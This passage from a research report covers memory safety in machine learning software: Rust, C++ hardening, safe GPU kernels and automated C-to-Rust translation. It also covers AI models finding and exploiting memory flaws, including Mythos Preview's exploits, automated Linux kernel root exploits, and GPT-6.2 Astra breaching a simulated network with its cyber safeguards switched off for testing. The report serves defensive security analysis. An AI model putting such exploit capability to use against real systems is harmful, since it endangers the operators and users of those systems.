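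Vander Stoep suggests several reasons why unsafe Rust has done better than expected. Most of the compiler's checks still apply inside an unsafe block, programmers usually wrap the block in a small function with a safe interface, and reviewers examine unsafe code more closely. The last reason may not apply in a project with few experienced Rust reviewers.

Memory errors can also come from Rust's standard library. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found with an AI system. Much of the library consists of safe functions built on unsafe code, and in these cases the unsafe code relied on conditions that were not guaranteed, such as a user-supplied function behaving correctly. A program with no unsafe blocks of its own could therefore trigger a memory error.

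The Rust compiler has had bugs too. Anthropic's researchers came across one that was more than seven years old while testing ways to find logic bugs with language models (*Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, Anthropic, 2026). *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it let a five-line program written entirely in safe Rust read memory after releasing it. An outsider who can only send requests to a server can exploit the bug only if the server's developers happened to write code of the same unusual form.

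Such discoveries make Rust's CVE count look worse than it is. Rust developers generally blame a library if safe code could cause a memory error through it, even if no real program does. C developers usually blame the caller for passing a bad address, and nobody issues a CVE for the function. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, warns against comparing the two languages' counts because people treat potential memory errors differently in each.

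### Ways to make C++ safer

Many organisations will keep large amounts of C++ whatever language they choose for new code. Google itself has added bounds checks to the standard C++ data structures in Chrome and in the code behind its online services. In the announcement quoted in Slashdot's *What Happened After Google Retrofitted Memory Safety Onto Its C++ Codebase?*, Google said that these checks eliminate a significant class of out-of-bounds errors but will not make C++ fully memory-safe. The checks do not cover code that uses raw pointers instead of the standard structures, as a lot of numerical code does.

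Other people want to change the language, the compiler or the processor.

| Approach | Prominent advocates | How it works | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened libraries | Google | Standard data structures check each access | Raw pointers stay unchecked |
| Safety profiles | Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++ | The compiler enforces rules that ban risky features | Developers must change code that breaks the rules |
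| Fil-C | Its author, Filip Pizlo | A special compiler tracks what each pointer may access | Extra work while the program runs |
| Memory tagging | Arm and Google | The processor compares a tag on the pointer with one on the memory | Some errors get through by chance |
| CHERI | University of Cambridge and SRI International | The processor stores limits with each pointer and enforces them | New processors, and pointers twice as long |

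Arm's version of memory tagging attaches a 4-bit tag to every 16 bytes of memory, so the tags are about 3 percent of the size of the memory they protect. Four bits allow 16 different tags, so if the tags are random, a stray pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of carrying the right one. An attacker's first attempt will probably crash the program, but a server that restarts automatically gives the attacker more attempts.

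CHERI's limits are exact, so an attacker cannot get past them by luck. Its longer pointers would add little to the size of a model, because weights contain no pointers. But both technologies protect memory accesses by the main processor, so neither would check the addresses that a CUDA kernel calculates on today's NVIDIA GPUs.

Fil-C needs no new hardware. Sarnacki (2026) explains in *Memory Safety Absolutists* that a C or C++ program compiled with Fil-C stops when it makes an out-of-bounds access or uses memory that has been freed. Pizlo argues that this makes Fil-C safer than Rust, whose unsafe blocks can bypass the checks, and Andrew Kelley, the creator of the Zig language, takes a similar view. Sarnacki hopes Fil-C succeeds but finds much of this criticism of Rust disingenuous. For protecting weights, Fil-C and Rust differ less than the argument suggests, because a program that stops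 at an invalid access does not leak data through it. Rust still has the advantage that its compiler finds many of these errors before anyone runs the program.

Google also still searches for bugs on a large scale. Its OSS-Fuzz service has helped developers find and fix over 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 open-source projects, according to Google (2024). But the company considers searching insufficient on its own, because developers must keep testing and fixing for as long as they keep adding errors.

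### US guidance on memory-safe languages

The June 2025 guide from CISA and the NSA, *Memory Safe Languages: Reducing Vulnerabilities in Modern Software Development*, identifies the main obstacles to adoption and recommends library support, better tools and training for developers. The agencies consider the speed and compatibility problems surmountable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA and CISA Urge Adoption of Memory Safe Languages for Safety*. They do not ask organisations to rewrite everything, and ITPro reports that they accept that other languages remain "practical necessities" in some places, such as older systems and third-party libraries.

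The guidance counts Python as memory-safe, so a company could describe its machine learning software as mostly memory-safe despite all the native code underneath.

The US government does not appear to have made any of these recommendations compulsory since then, and the agency behind them has less capacity to promote them. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) describes CISA in October 2026 as still recovering from major staff cuts. The two heads of its Secure by Design programme, which had made memory-safe languages a central aim, have left. They had persuaded hundreds of companies to sign a pledge to build safer products. *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they now want to expand that work from outside government.

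### What carries over to machine learning code

Machine learning code is younger than Android's and grows faster, so it has had less time to lose its errors. If a code base grows at a steady rate and nobody deletes anything, the average line has this fraction of the errors in a new line:

growth rate ÷ (growth rate + decay rate)

If errors last 2.5 years on average, their decay rate is 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4 per year. A project that doubles every six years, as in Google's simulation, has a growth rate of 0.116 per year, and its average line has 22 percent as many errors as a new line. For a project that doubles every year, the growth rate is 0.693 and the average line has 63 percent as many errors as a new one. If the two teams were equally careful, the faster-growing project would therefore have nearly three times as many errors per line.

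Rapid growth also makes a change of language more effective. If a codebase doubles every year for three years, seven-eighths of the resulting code will be new. A team that wrote all its new code in a memory-safe language over that period would end up with a mostly memory-safe codebase without rewriting any old code.

The assumption that old code stays unchanged holds less well for machine learning. Engineers rewrite GPU kernels for new hardware and kinds of model, and keep adding features to servers. In llama.cpp, both the option to unload idle models and later changes to the RPC server introduced new memory errors. Errors in such code may never decline as they did in Android's older C++.

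Android's team could replace C++ with Rust in nearly any new component because both run on the same processor. Google's figures don't cover CUDA kernels. They apply more directly to the surrounding code, such as file parsers, image decoders, request handlers and drivers. Google is working with Arm and the software company Collabora to write, in Rust, the part of a GPU driver that runs inside the operating system. This work is separate from NVIDIA's drivers for data centre GPUs.

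In an AI system, new Rust code would have to exchange tensors with PyTorch and other C++ libraries, and Ollama's overflows show how code in a safe language can pass a bad length to code in an unsafe one. Android has the same problem, and Google treats safe connections between languages as a main part of the migration. In 2024, it gave the Rust Foundation $1 million to support such work. An AI company that copied Android's rule about new code without similar work on these connections would probably benefit less.

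## Machine learning software rewritten in memory-safe languages

AI developers have begun to follow Android's example, but mostly in code that doesn't do a model's arithmetic. They have written tokenizers, request handlers and a GPU driver in Rust, and NVIDIA has adopted SPARK, a language designed so that code can be checked by mathematical proof, for some of its firmware. The arithmetic code is still mostly C++ and CUDA, and the new components call it.

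### Tokenizers, Candle and Dynamo

A tokenizer splits a prompt into numbered tokens before a model processes it. Because it handles every prompt an outsider sends, it is a good candidate for a memory-safe language, and Hugging Face wrote its tokenizers library in Rust. Dynamo, NVIDIA's open-source framework for serving large models across many machines, uses this library. NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.3.0* (2026), release notes from July, reports a rise from about 189 to 275 requests per second on the tokenization path. The engineers achieved this by cutting unnecessary copying, metric lookups and logging, without removing any bounds checks.

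Dynamo's web server is also written in Rust. It does work that an inference server would otherwise do, but it still passes each request to vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM, which run the model with CUDA. A mistake like the stack overflow in Triton's HTTP code is very unlikely in safe Rust. But Dynamo doesn't make the native libraries that vLLM uses any safer, so a malicious video could still exploit a decoder if Dynamo passed it on.

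The July release also made Dynamo's GPU Memory Service ready for production. The service lets several workers share one copy of the weights in GPU memory instead of each loading its own. The installation guide for an earlier version, 0.8.1, describes it as NVIDIA's Python package with a C++ extension. At least in that version, the part of Dynamo that handles the weights most directly was partly written in a memory-unsafe language. Dynamo is developing quickly, and NVIDIA's *Releases (machine-readable)* lists version 1.6.0, from 22 October 2026, as the current stable release.

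Candle, also from Hugging Face, is a Rust machine learning framework that some programs use instead of PyTorch. Rust protects the code that creates and passes around tensors, but on an NVIDIA GPU Candle still needs kernels to do the arithmetic. Elibol, Roesch and colleagues (2026) report in *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* that Candle now has an optional feature for writing those kernels in safe Rust, and includes one such kernel for mixture-of-experts models.

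These are public projects, mainly from NVIDIA and Hugging Face. They are weak evidence of which languages Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI use in their own training and serving systems, which may contain much more or much less Rust.

### The Nova driver and SPARK firmware

Nova is an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs, written in Rust. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers* (2026), it is meant to replace Nouveau, an older open-source driver. Nova is separate from the driver that NVIDIA supplies with CUDA, so finishing it would not by itself change which driver AI data centres run.

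Nova also supports few data centre GPUs so far. In January 2026, Tabi (2026, *gpu*) posted patches with basic support for Turing, a 2018 GPU generation, and incomplete support for the GA100 chip. In June, PenguinPulse (2026, *Nova Open-Source Driver Nears Hopper/Blackwell GPU Enablement*) reported that patches for Hopper and Blackwell, two newer generations common in AI data centres, had reached their twelfth version. Larabel (2026, *NVIDIA's Nova Driver Continues Being Built Up In Linux 7.2*) described the driver that month as still taking shape. Two of its developers gave a talk on its status and roadmap in October (Krummrich and Hubbard, 2026, *Nova*).

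Nova's design could also help cloud companies that divide a GPU among customers. According to Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*, the host machine would run only a small part of the driver, and each customer's virtual machine would run the rest. The developers give stability as their reason, but running less code on the host also leaves an attacker less to exploit there.

Firmware on the GPU itself handles much of the GPU's management, and Nova only sends commands to that firmware. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how a security processor on recent GPUs checks the signature on start-up firmware before running it. A valid signature means that the firmware is genuine, but it may still contain memory errors.

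*Exterminating Buffer Overflows and Other Embarrassing Vulnerabilities with SPARK Ada on Tegra* (Ochem, 2020) reports that NVIDIA has been looking at SPARK for its most sensitive firmware since 2018. SPARK is a subset of Ada, an older language for high-reliability software. Programmers add contracts to their functions, and a tool tries to prove that the program always obeys them. For example, if a function returns item *i* from a list of ten, its contract requires *i* to be between 1 and 10, and the tool checks whether any call could pass 11. Rust would usually compile the program anyway and stop it if *i* was 11. Firmware that stops may disable the whole device, so a proof beforehand is more useful there than in a web server.

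Elektor's *Ada and SPARK enter the automotive ISO-26262 market with NVIDIA* reports that NVIDIA used Ada and SPARK for some of the most critical parts of DRIVE OS, its operating system for self-driving vehicles. AdaCore's *NVIDIA Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era* presents the switch as a success, but AdaCore sells SPARK tools. It is unclear how much of the firmware in data centre GPUs is now written in SPARK.

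### Rust's ownership rules and GPU threads

GPU kernels are the hardest part to rewrite in a memory-safe language. Rust allows either one reference that can change a piece of data, or any number that can only read it, at a time. This prevents data races, because no thread can change data that another is using.

In a kernel that adds two tensors, thousands of threads receive the address of the same output tensor, but each writes a different element, so the kernel is safe. Rust's compiler still rejects it, because Rust forbids threads from sharing write access to one array and the compiler does not account for each thread having a different number. The programmer can use raw pointers in an unsafe block instead, but then loses most of the benefit of using Rust.

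Shared memory is harder still, because threads in a block use it to read each other's results. Suppose 256 threads each store a number there and one thread then adds them up. If the programmer forgets to make all the threads wait for each other between the two steps, the total may be wrong even though every address is valid.

Experienced programmers also introduce race conditions. *Race conditions in persistent kernels*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, describes races in kernels where shared memory alternates between ordinary threads and newer hardware that moves data in the background. The programmers found the problem first in their own code, then found the same pattern in other kernels.

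### Rust compilers for GPUs

The older Rust-CUDA project relies largely on unsafe code for kernels. Its documentation, Rust GPU's *Safety*, warns that CUDA's design makes many of the conditions necessary for safety impossible to prove before the program runs.

NVIDIA's cuda-oxide compiler handles the simplest pattern, in which each thread writes one element. NVIDIA's *The Safety Model* explains that each thread gets a special index, which only trusted functions can create from the hardware's thread numbers. The output array accepts only this kind of index and returns nothing if the index is outside the array. In the earlier example of 1,024 threads and 1,000 elements, the 24 surplus threads would have no element to write to.

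A program finds an element's position in a table by multiplying the row number by the table's width and adding the column number. If one thread uses a width of 256 and another uses 128, row 1 for the first and row 2 for the second both start at position 256, and the threads overwrite each other's data. To prevent this, cuda-oxide makes the width part of the index's type, so the compiler rejects a program that mixes widths.

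Shared memory still requires unsafe code, and NVIDIA's *Shared Memory and Synchronization* warns that an out-of-bounds index there has undefined results. Programmers also have to manage the newest matrix hardware by hand. According to the documentation, a kernel without unsafe blocks has no races, except that cuda-oxide accepts an ordinary mutable array as an input, and all the threads can then write to it. A search for the word "unsafe" would miss this exception.

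*GPU Offload in Rust* (Drehwald, Domínguez and colleagues, 2026) describes support for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs built into the main Rust compiler. The design divides an array among threads according to a chosen strategy. The compiler can't check that the parts don't overlap, so whoever writes the strategy has to guarantee it, but people who use the strategy need no unsafe code. Shared memory remains unsafe here too.

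The researchers compared their system with C++ on part of RAJAPerf, a set of scientific computing benchmarks. On an NVIDIA H100, the Rust versions ranged from 11 percent faster to 46 percent slower than CUDA. On an AMD MI250X, they ranged from 32 percent faster to 43 percent slower. The two worst results on the H100 came from very small loops, where minor compiler decisions have a large effect. The choice of interface had a much larger effect. A convenient mode that copies data to and from the GPU at every launch could be over 400 times slower than one in which the programmer controls the copying.

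### Tile-based languages

cuTile Rust, a system by Elibol and colleagues at NVIDIA and Hugging Face, avoids the problem of individual threads by having the programmer write a kernel as if one thread processed a whole tile, or block of numbers. The compiler then divides the tile among real threads and manages their shared memory.

Before launching the kernel, the program splits the output into tiles that don't overlap and gives each tile to one copy of the kernel. Each tile then has a single owner that can change it, as Rust requires. A tensor of 1,000 numbers split into tiles of 128 needs eight tiles, and the last one extends 24 positions past the end of the tensor. The system discards any writes to those positions.

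The researchers illustrate the benefit with a bug in a kernel that rearranges the output of a model's attention heads (parts of a layer that process the text in parallel). The programmer leaves the head's number out of the destination, so copies of the kernel for different heads write to the same place. In ten runs, about 8 percent of the output changed from one run to the next, and 98 to 99 percent of it was wrong. Other tile-based languages, including OpenAI's Triton, allow this mistake because the programmer chooses where each tile goes. In safe cuTile Rust, each copy of the kernel can write only to the tile it owns.

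Elibol and colleagues prove that safe kernels have no data races, assuming the compiler and supporting software work correctly. Preventing out-of-bounds access still requires checks, and their main advance is deciding where to put them. Suppose a program multiplies a matrix with 4,096 columns by one with only 4,000 rows, in steps of 64 columns and 64 rows. The first matrix takes 64 steps and the second takes 63. The CPU can compare these two numbers once and refuse to launch the kernel, so the GPU never has to check.

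For two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, at the tile size the researchers tested, checking every access would require about 2.1 million checks. Their compiler reduces this to three, all done before the launch. The table gives the added running time on an RTX 5090.

| Kernel | Checks at every access | Checks moved where possible |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 17 percent | None measurable |
| Attention | 22 percent | 2 percent |

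The memory-safe matrix multiplication reached 98 percent of the speed of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's hand-tuned library, on a B200 data centre GPU. This is strong evidence that bounds checks can be fast enough for GPU code, at least for regular operations such as matrix multiplication.

The researchers also tested Grout, a program for running Qwen3 language models. It has 25 kernels, 22 of them entirely safe, though it leaves its largest matrix multiplications to cuBLAS. On an RTX 5090 it produced up to 171 tokens per second, compared with 164 for vLLM and 166 for SGLang. The tests ran one request at a time, whereas a large service processes many together.

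Some kernels, such as histograms, do not fit the tile model well. A histogram kernel adds each number to a total that depends on the number's value, so the compiler cannot assign the totals to owners in advance, and cuTile Rust requires unsafe code for it. Checks on values that a kernel reads from GPU memory, such as the group numbers that caused GPTQModel's out-of-bounds read, also have to stay in the kernel.

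Descend, a research language from 2023, stays closer to CUDA's model of individual threads. According to Elibol and colleagues, its types record which groups of threads run a piece of code and which memory they use. NVIDIA proposes similar types for cuda-oxide, so that the compiler could reject a wait that only some of a block's threads would reach. Unlike cuTile Rust, which works within Rust's existing type system, Descend would require programmers to learn a new language.

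### The boundary between safe and native code

A Rust program that calls a C library or launches a CUDA C++ kernel has to convert its data into a form the native code can use. A wrong length can then lead to an out-of-bounds access in that code, as Ollama's flaws showed. Suppose a Rust program has an array of 1,000 four-byte numbers and passes a C function the length in bytes, 4,000. If the function expects a count of numbers, it will read 16,000 bytes, 12,000 of them beyond the end of the array. The C code works as documented, and the Rust compiler cannot detect that the units are wrong.

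The usual remedy is a small wrapper that takes the whole Rust array and gets the length from it, but CUDA has many functions to wrap. The documentation for *cudarc*, a Rust library of such wrappers, warns that a lot of unsafe code will remain.

CPU and GPU code may pass arrays differently. Drehwald and colleagues found that their compiler passed an array as two separate values on CPUs and AMD GPUs, but as a single block of two numbers on NVIDIA GPUs. cuda-oxide avoids the mismatch by always splitting an array into an address and a length, as NVIDIA's *Memory and Data Movement* explains. Drehwald and colleagues want automatic checks for such differences before they support more complicated types.

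Timing also causes errors, because a CPU program usually continues while the GPU works. If a function ends and Rust frees an array that a GPU kernel is still writing to, the result is a use-after-free, even though the CPU and GPU code each look correct on their own. cuTile Rust prevents this by keeping the arrays in memory until the GPU has finished.

### Automated translation from C to Rust

*Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of old code by hand would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 per line. Wallach manages TRACTOR, a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that aims to automate this work. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* says the translated code should match the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer's. Six teams began in June 2025, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates their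 work. When Wallach reported on the first small tests in early 2026, it was too soon to say which approach worked best.

An older tool, c2rust, already translates C to Rust automatically, but Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* points out that the tool's output is unsafe Rust. Such a translation can have the same memory errors as the original.

Intel's team uses language models instead. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes a tool that translates one function or data structure at a time, starting with those that others depend on. The tool gives the model the relevant Rust code translated so far and examples of how the C code uses the piece. The compiler rejects any unsafe block in the translation, and the model tries again until the code compiles or the attempts run out. The tool then connects the new piece to the remaining C code and runs the available tests.

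The researchers tried it on 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each. The table shows how many translations passed all their tests.

| Model | Without test feedback | With test feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 | 75 |

These are good results, although some projects had only one test. Stronger models have come out since.

In a larger trial without tests, the tool translated about 112,000 lines of C from a program built on libgit2, a library for the version control system Git. The Rust version compiled and had no unsafe blocks, but several commands crashed and some file-handling functions were empty placeholders. The researchers spent about eight hours and $6.50 repairing it with another AI tool. The official benchmark then ran, and the one command they checked in detail gave exactly the right output.

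The translation cost roughly $2,500, or two cents per line, at about 55 cents for each of 4,600 pieces. That is a tiny fraction of the estimate Wallach cites, but it leaves out most of the testing a company would want before relying on the result. Wallach considers it harder to produce evidence that two programs are equivalent than to translate the code.

Also, only the translated core is free of unsafe blocks. If other programs still call the library from C, it needs wrappers, which normally contain unsafe code. Arvinte and Cornelius accept this as a temporary stage.

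TRACTOR covers C, whereas frameworks such as PyTorch are written mostly in C++ and CUDA. It could still help AI companies rewrite the C libraries these frameworks rely on, particularly the ones that decode images and video.

### Rewriting only the parsers

Wallach recommends rewriting parsers first, the code that turns untrusted bytes into a program's data. Wallach roughly estimates that hand-written parsers are "(arguably)" the source of 80 percent of CVEs in C and C++. The flaws in llama.cpp's file loader and vLLM's video decoder are better evidence for starting there. Attackers can reach parsers directly, and parsers are small compared with a framework and often have simple interfaces.

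Cost and speed are weaker objections to a partial rewrite than to a full one, because there is less code to replace and a parser's safety checks take little time. A library that almost nobody can reach from outside may still not be worth rewriting.

New bugs are a more serious concern. In Intel's translation of libgit2, one crash came from code that compared the addresses of two objects instead of their contents, so the comparison was always false. Safe Rust allows such comparisons. A similar mistake in a permission check could let an attacker in or lock everyone out. Rust programs can also stop unexpectedly. Wallach attributes a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 to code that tried to use a missing value.

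A safe parser also does not protect the native code behind it unless developers write checks for whatever that code requires of a file.

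## Claude Mythos Preview and the automated search for memory errors

Developers will not soon replace most of the C and C++ beneath machine learning software, so for now its security depends on people finding and fixing the remaining memory errors. In 2026, AI systems made these errors much cheaper to find, but developers have not fixed them as quickly. The delay matters because attackers can use similar systems to find the same errors.

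### What Anthropic published in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April 2026. It initially limited access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies and open-source developers use the model to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

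*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these flaws. The table lists four of them. The age of the FreeBSD flaw comes from Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*.

| Software | Class and cause | Age | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system | Write through a null pointer, after a missing range check | 27 years | An outsider could crash the machine |
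| FreeBSD's network file server | Memory corruption | 17 years | An outsider could run code as root |
| FFmpeg, a video library | Out-of-bounds write, from a mismatch between integer sizes | 16 years | Crash, hard to exploit further |
| A virtual machine monitor in a memory-safe language | Out-of-bounds write in an unsafe operation | Not given | A customer could crash the host |

OpenBSD's developers had fixed their flaw by the time of the announcement, and FFmpeg's developers had fixed at least three. The virtual machine monitor, which isolates cloud customers who share a machine, had no patch yet, so the researchers did not name it. Its flaw, like the one in Google's CrabbyAVIF, was in code that bypasses the programming language's checks.

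Anthropic does not appear to have published the share of memory errors among all its findings. The post mainly describes memory errors, but the researchers were looking for them. Carlini and colleagues explain that critical software is mostly in C and C++, that the errors left in such well-audited code are a hard test for a model, and that their team knows this kind of flaw best. Memory errors are also easy to confirm. AddressSanitizer detects invalid memory accesses while a program runs, which makes a model's false claims easy to reject. The post therefore can't be used to judge whether 70 percent is still the right figure for C and C++. If other AI searches rely on the same tool, memory errors may become a larger share of the public record simply because they are easier to check than, say, a missing login.

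The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000. FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, and inference servers that accept video depend on libraries like it.

Carlini and colleagues report that many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. This weakens Google's case for leaving old C++ code alone, which depends on people having already found most of its flaws.

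By April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws. Anthropic had hired security contractors to check reports before sending them. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Mythos Preview's clearest advance was turning known flaws into working attacks. Carlini and colleagues tested it on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already patched. It produced a working exploit 181 times, whereas an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while two earlier models took full control of none. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call this improvement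 in exploit development a step-change and cite it as a main reason for the model's limited release.

If a model can cheaply do the skilled work of turning a crash into a takeover, operators should reassess flaws such as Triton's stack overflows, which have been publicly shown only to cause crashes.

Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, supports the claim about exploits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

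The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark hard enough to separate the leading models, so it counted CVEs from 21 organisations. The number of high and critical flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a library for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

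Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and assesses severity more accurately. This may be valuable because people have limited time to check reports.

### The Linux kernel and a simulated company network

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a $1.2 million run of an automated system that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that the system also built a working exploit for each one, at about $1,280 per flaw. The kernel is written mostly in C, so many of the 948 flaws are probably memory errors.

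All of them are privilege escalations, which help only an attacker who can already run code on the machine. But an operator who runs a video decoder in its own container, away from the weights, relies on the host's kernel to isolate the decoder. A large supply of cheap kernel exploits weakens that protection until the operator installs the patches.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models could get through a whole simulated company network, called Zero Energy. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network had been through a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

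The conditions favoured the model, because the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave it a head start. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

The result matters here because a flaw in an inference server or a file parser is often only the start of an attack, and models can now carry out many of the later steps too. It does not measure memory errors, since an intruder can also cross a network with stolen passwords or misconfigured accounts. An AI company that watches its network and limits outgoing traffic would be a harder target than Zero Energy, though the test does not measure how much harder.

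### Small models on ordinary GPUs

Access to the strongest models is restricted, but this protects defenders less than it would if finding memory errors required those models. De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, searched more than 4,000 C and C++ projects with a small open model, Intern-Decision-4B, on three desktop machines. The model reads a function, answers a fixed question, such as whether the code handles untrusted data, and returns a score rather than text.

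Conventional software does most of the searching. One set of programs searches a project's history for security fixes, then looks for similar code that the developers forgot to fix. Another looks for risky patterns, such as a copy whose length comes from the input. The model then ranks the functions these programs find, and stronger AI models and people examine those near the top. A flaw counted as confirmed only if it caused a crash both under AddressSanitizer and in a hardened build, and a reviewer accepted it.

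The small model is poor at identifying vulnerable functions by itself. Given one vulnerable and one harmless function, it scored the vulnerable one higher 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When patched functions replaced the harmless ones, the figure fell to 56 percent. In 71 comparisons between a vulnerable function and its own patched version, the model scored the vulnerable one higher in only 30, with 16 ties. The ranking still saved some work. In a test on 75 publicly known flaws, the system placed 16 among the top 25 functions in their projects, compared with about 11 for a random order of the same lists. The conventional programs had not flagged most of the others, so they were never ranked.

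The search produced 187 confirmed memory errors. The researchers rated 160 of them high or critical, but those ratings assume the worst case. They did not show that an attacker could reach every one through the program's normal inputs.

The reported results include several measures of false positives but no overall rate. In one pilot, 2 of 30 randomly chosen candidates were worth pursuing. After filtering and ranking, 9 of the top 30 were, so most of the best-ranked candidates were still false leads. In projects that had received little fuzzing, reviewers kept about a fifth of the strongest leads. Mature, heavily fuzzed code for cryptography, fonts and similar tasks yielded nothing.

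The total cost is unknown because the researchers did not record what they spent on the stronger models and human reviewers. The desktop machines list for $4,000 to $7,000 each, and a gaming PC ran the model about twice as fast as one of them. The researchers showed that a cheap search can produce useful leads, but not whether it lowers the cost per confirmed flaw.

De Wachter and colleagues name no affected project, so it is unclear whether the 187 include machine learning software. The PHOENIX study of PyTorch is still the clearest example of an AI search of such software. Machine learning projects change quickly and often copy code from one another, so a search for copies that missed a fix might work well on them.

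### Reports, fixes and maintainers

Anthropic publishes running totals of its search. The table shows the totals for 2 November 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside experts | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Marked as disclosed | 5,087 |
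| Marked as fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the last figure with the first and calls the result a staggering failure. That comparison is too harsh, because outside experts had not yet reviewed most of the candidates. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) also points out that these totals leave out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

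The fixes amount to 4 percent of the disclosed flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later figure of 629 confirmed patches, or 12 percent. Some of the increase may come from better records, since VulnCheck had already traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic. By any of these counts, most of the disclosed flaws had no confirmed fix almost eight months after Glasswing began.

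Human checking was the first bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledged this in October and offered free scans to projects that signed up. VulnCheck objects that the service leaves the checking to maintainers. Of 34 published reports to curl, its maintainers had judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine.

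Volunteers do much of this work. Gascón, who helps run the office that assigns CVEs for the OpenJS Foundation's JavaScript projects, describes the workload in *Newsletter #017* (2026). The office stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October so people could rest, following a similar break at curl. It still published 34 CVEs in September, its highest monthly total. JavaScript is memory-safe, so few of these are likely to be memory errors, but C projects have the same shortage of people. Delays like llama.cpp's with Cyera's reports will probably become more common.

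AI companies can take over some of the work. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme with Trail of Bits, security engineers review the model's findings before reporting them and help write the patches.

### The race between patching and exploitation

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run. They compare the new models to fuzzers, which worried people at first because attackers could use them but are now a standard defence. Defenders can search code before releasing it, and each old flaw that developers fix leaves attackers with one fewer to use. Fixing old flaws would be particularly important for protecting model weights if the most capable attackers keep stocks of undisclosed ones. AI can also help translate old parsers into Rust, which removes many errors without anyone having to find them.

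The opposing argument is that a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old code with the new and attack everyone who has not yet updated. The danger for a particular user lasts roughly

days exposed = days until the user installs the fix − days until attackers have an exploit

counting both from the day the fix comes out. The following figures are invented.

| | Days to install | Days to exploit | Days exposed |
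|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attackers, slow users | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Fast attackers, slow users | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| Fast attackers, fast users | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Faster exploits do the most harm to users who keep their old habits. If attackers found the flaw before the developers did, the second number is negative and the exposure is even longer.

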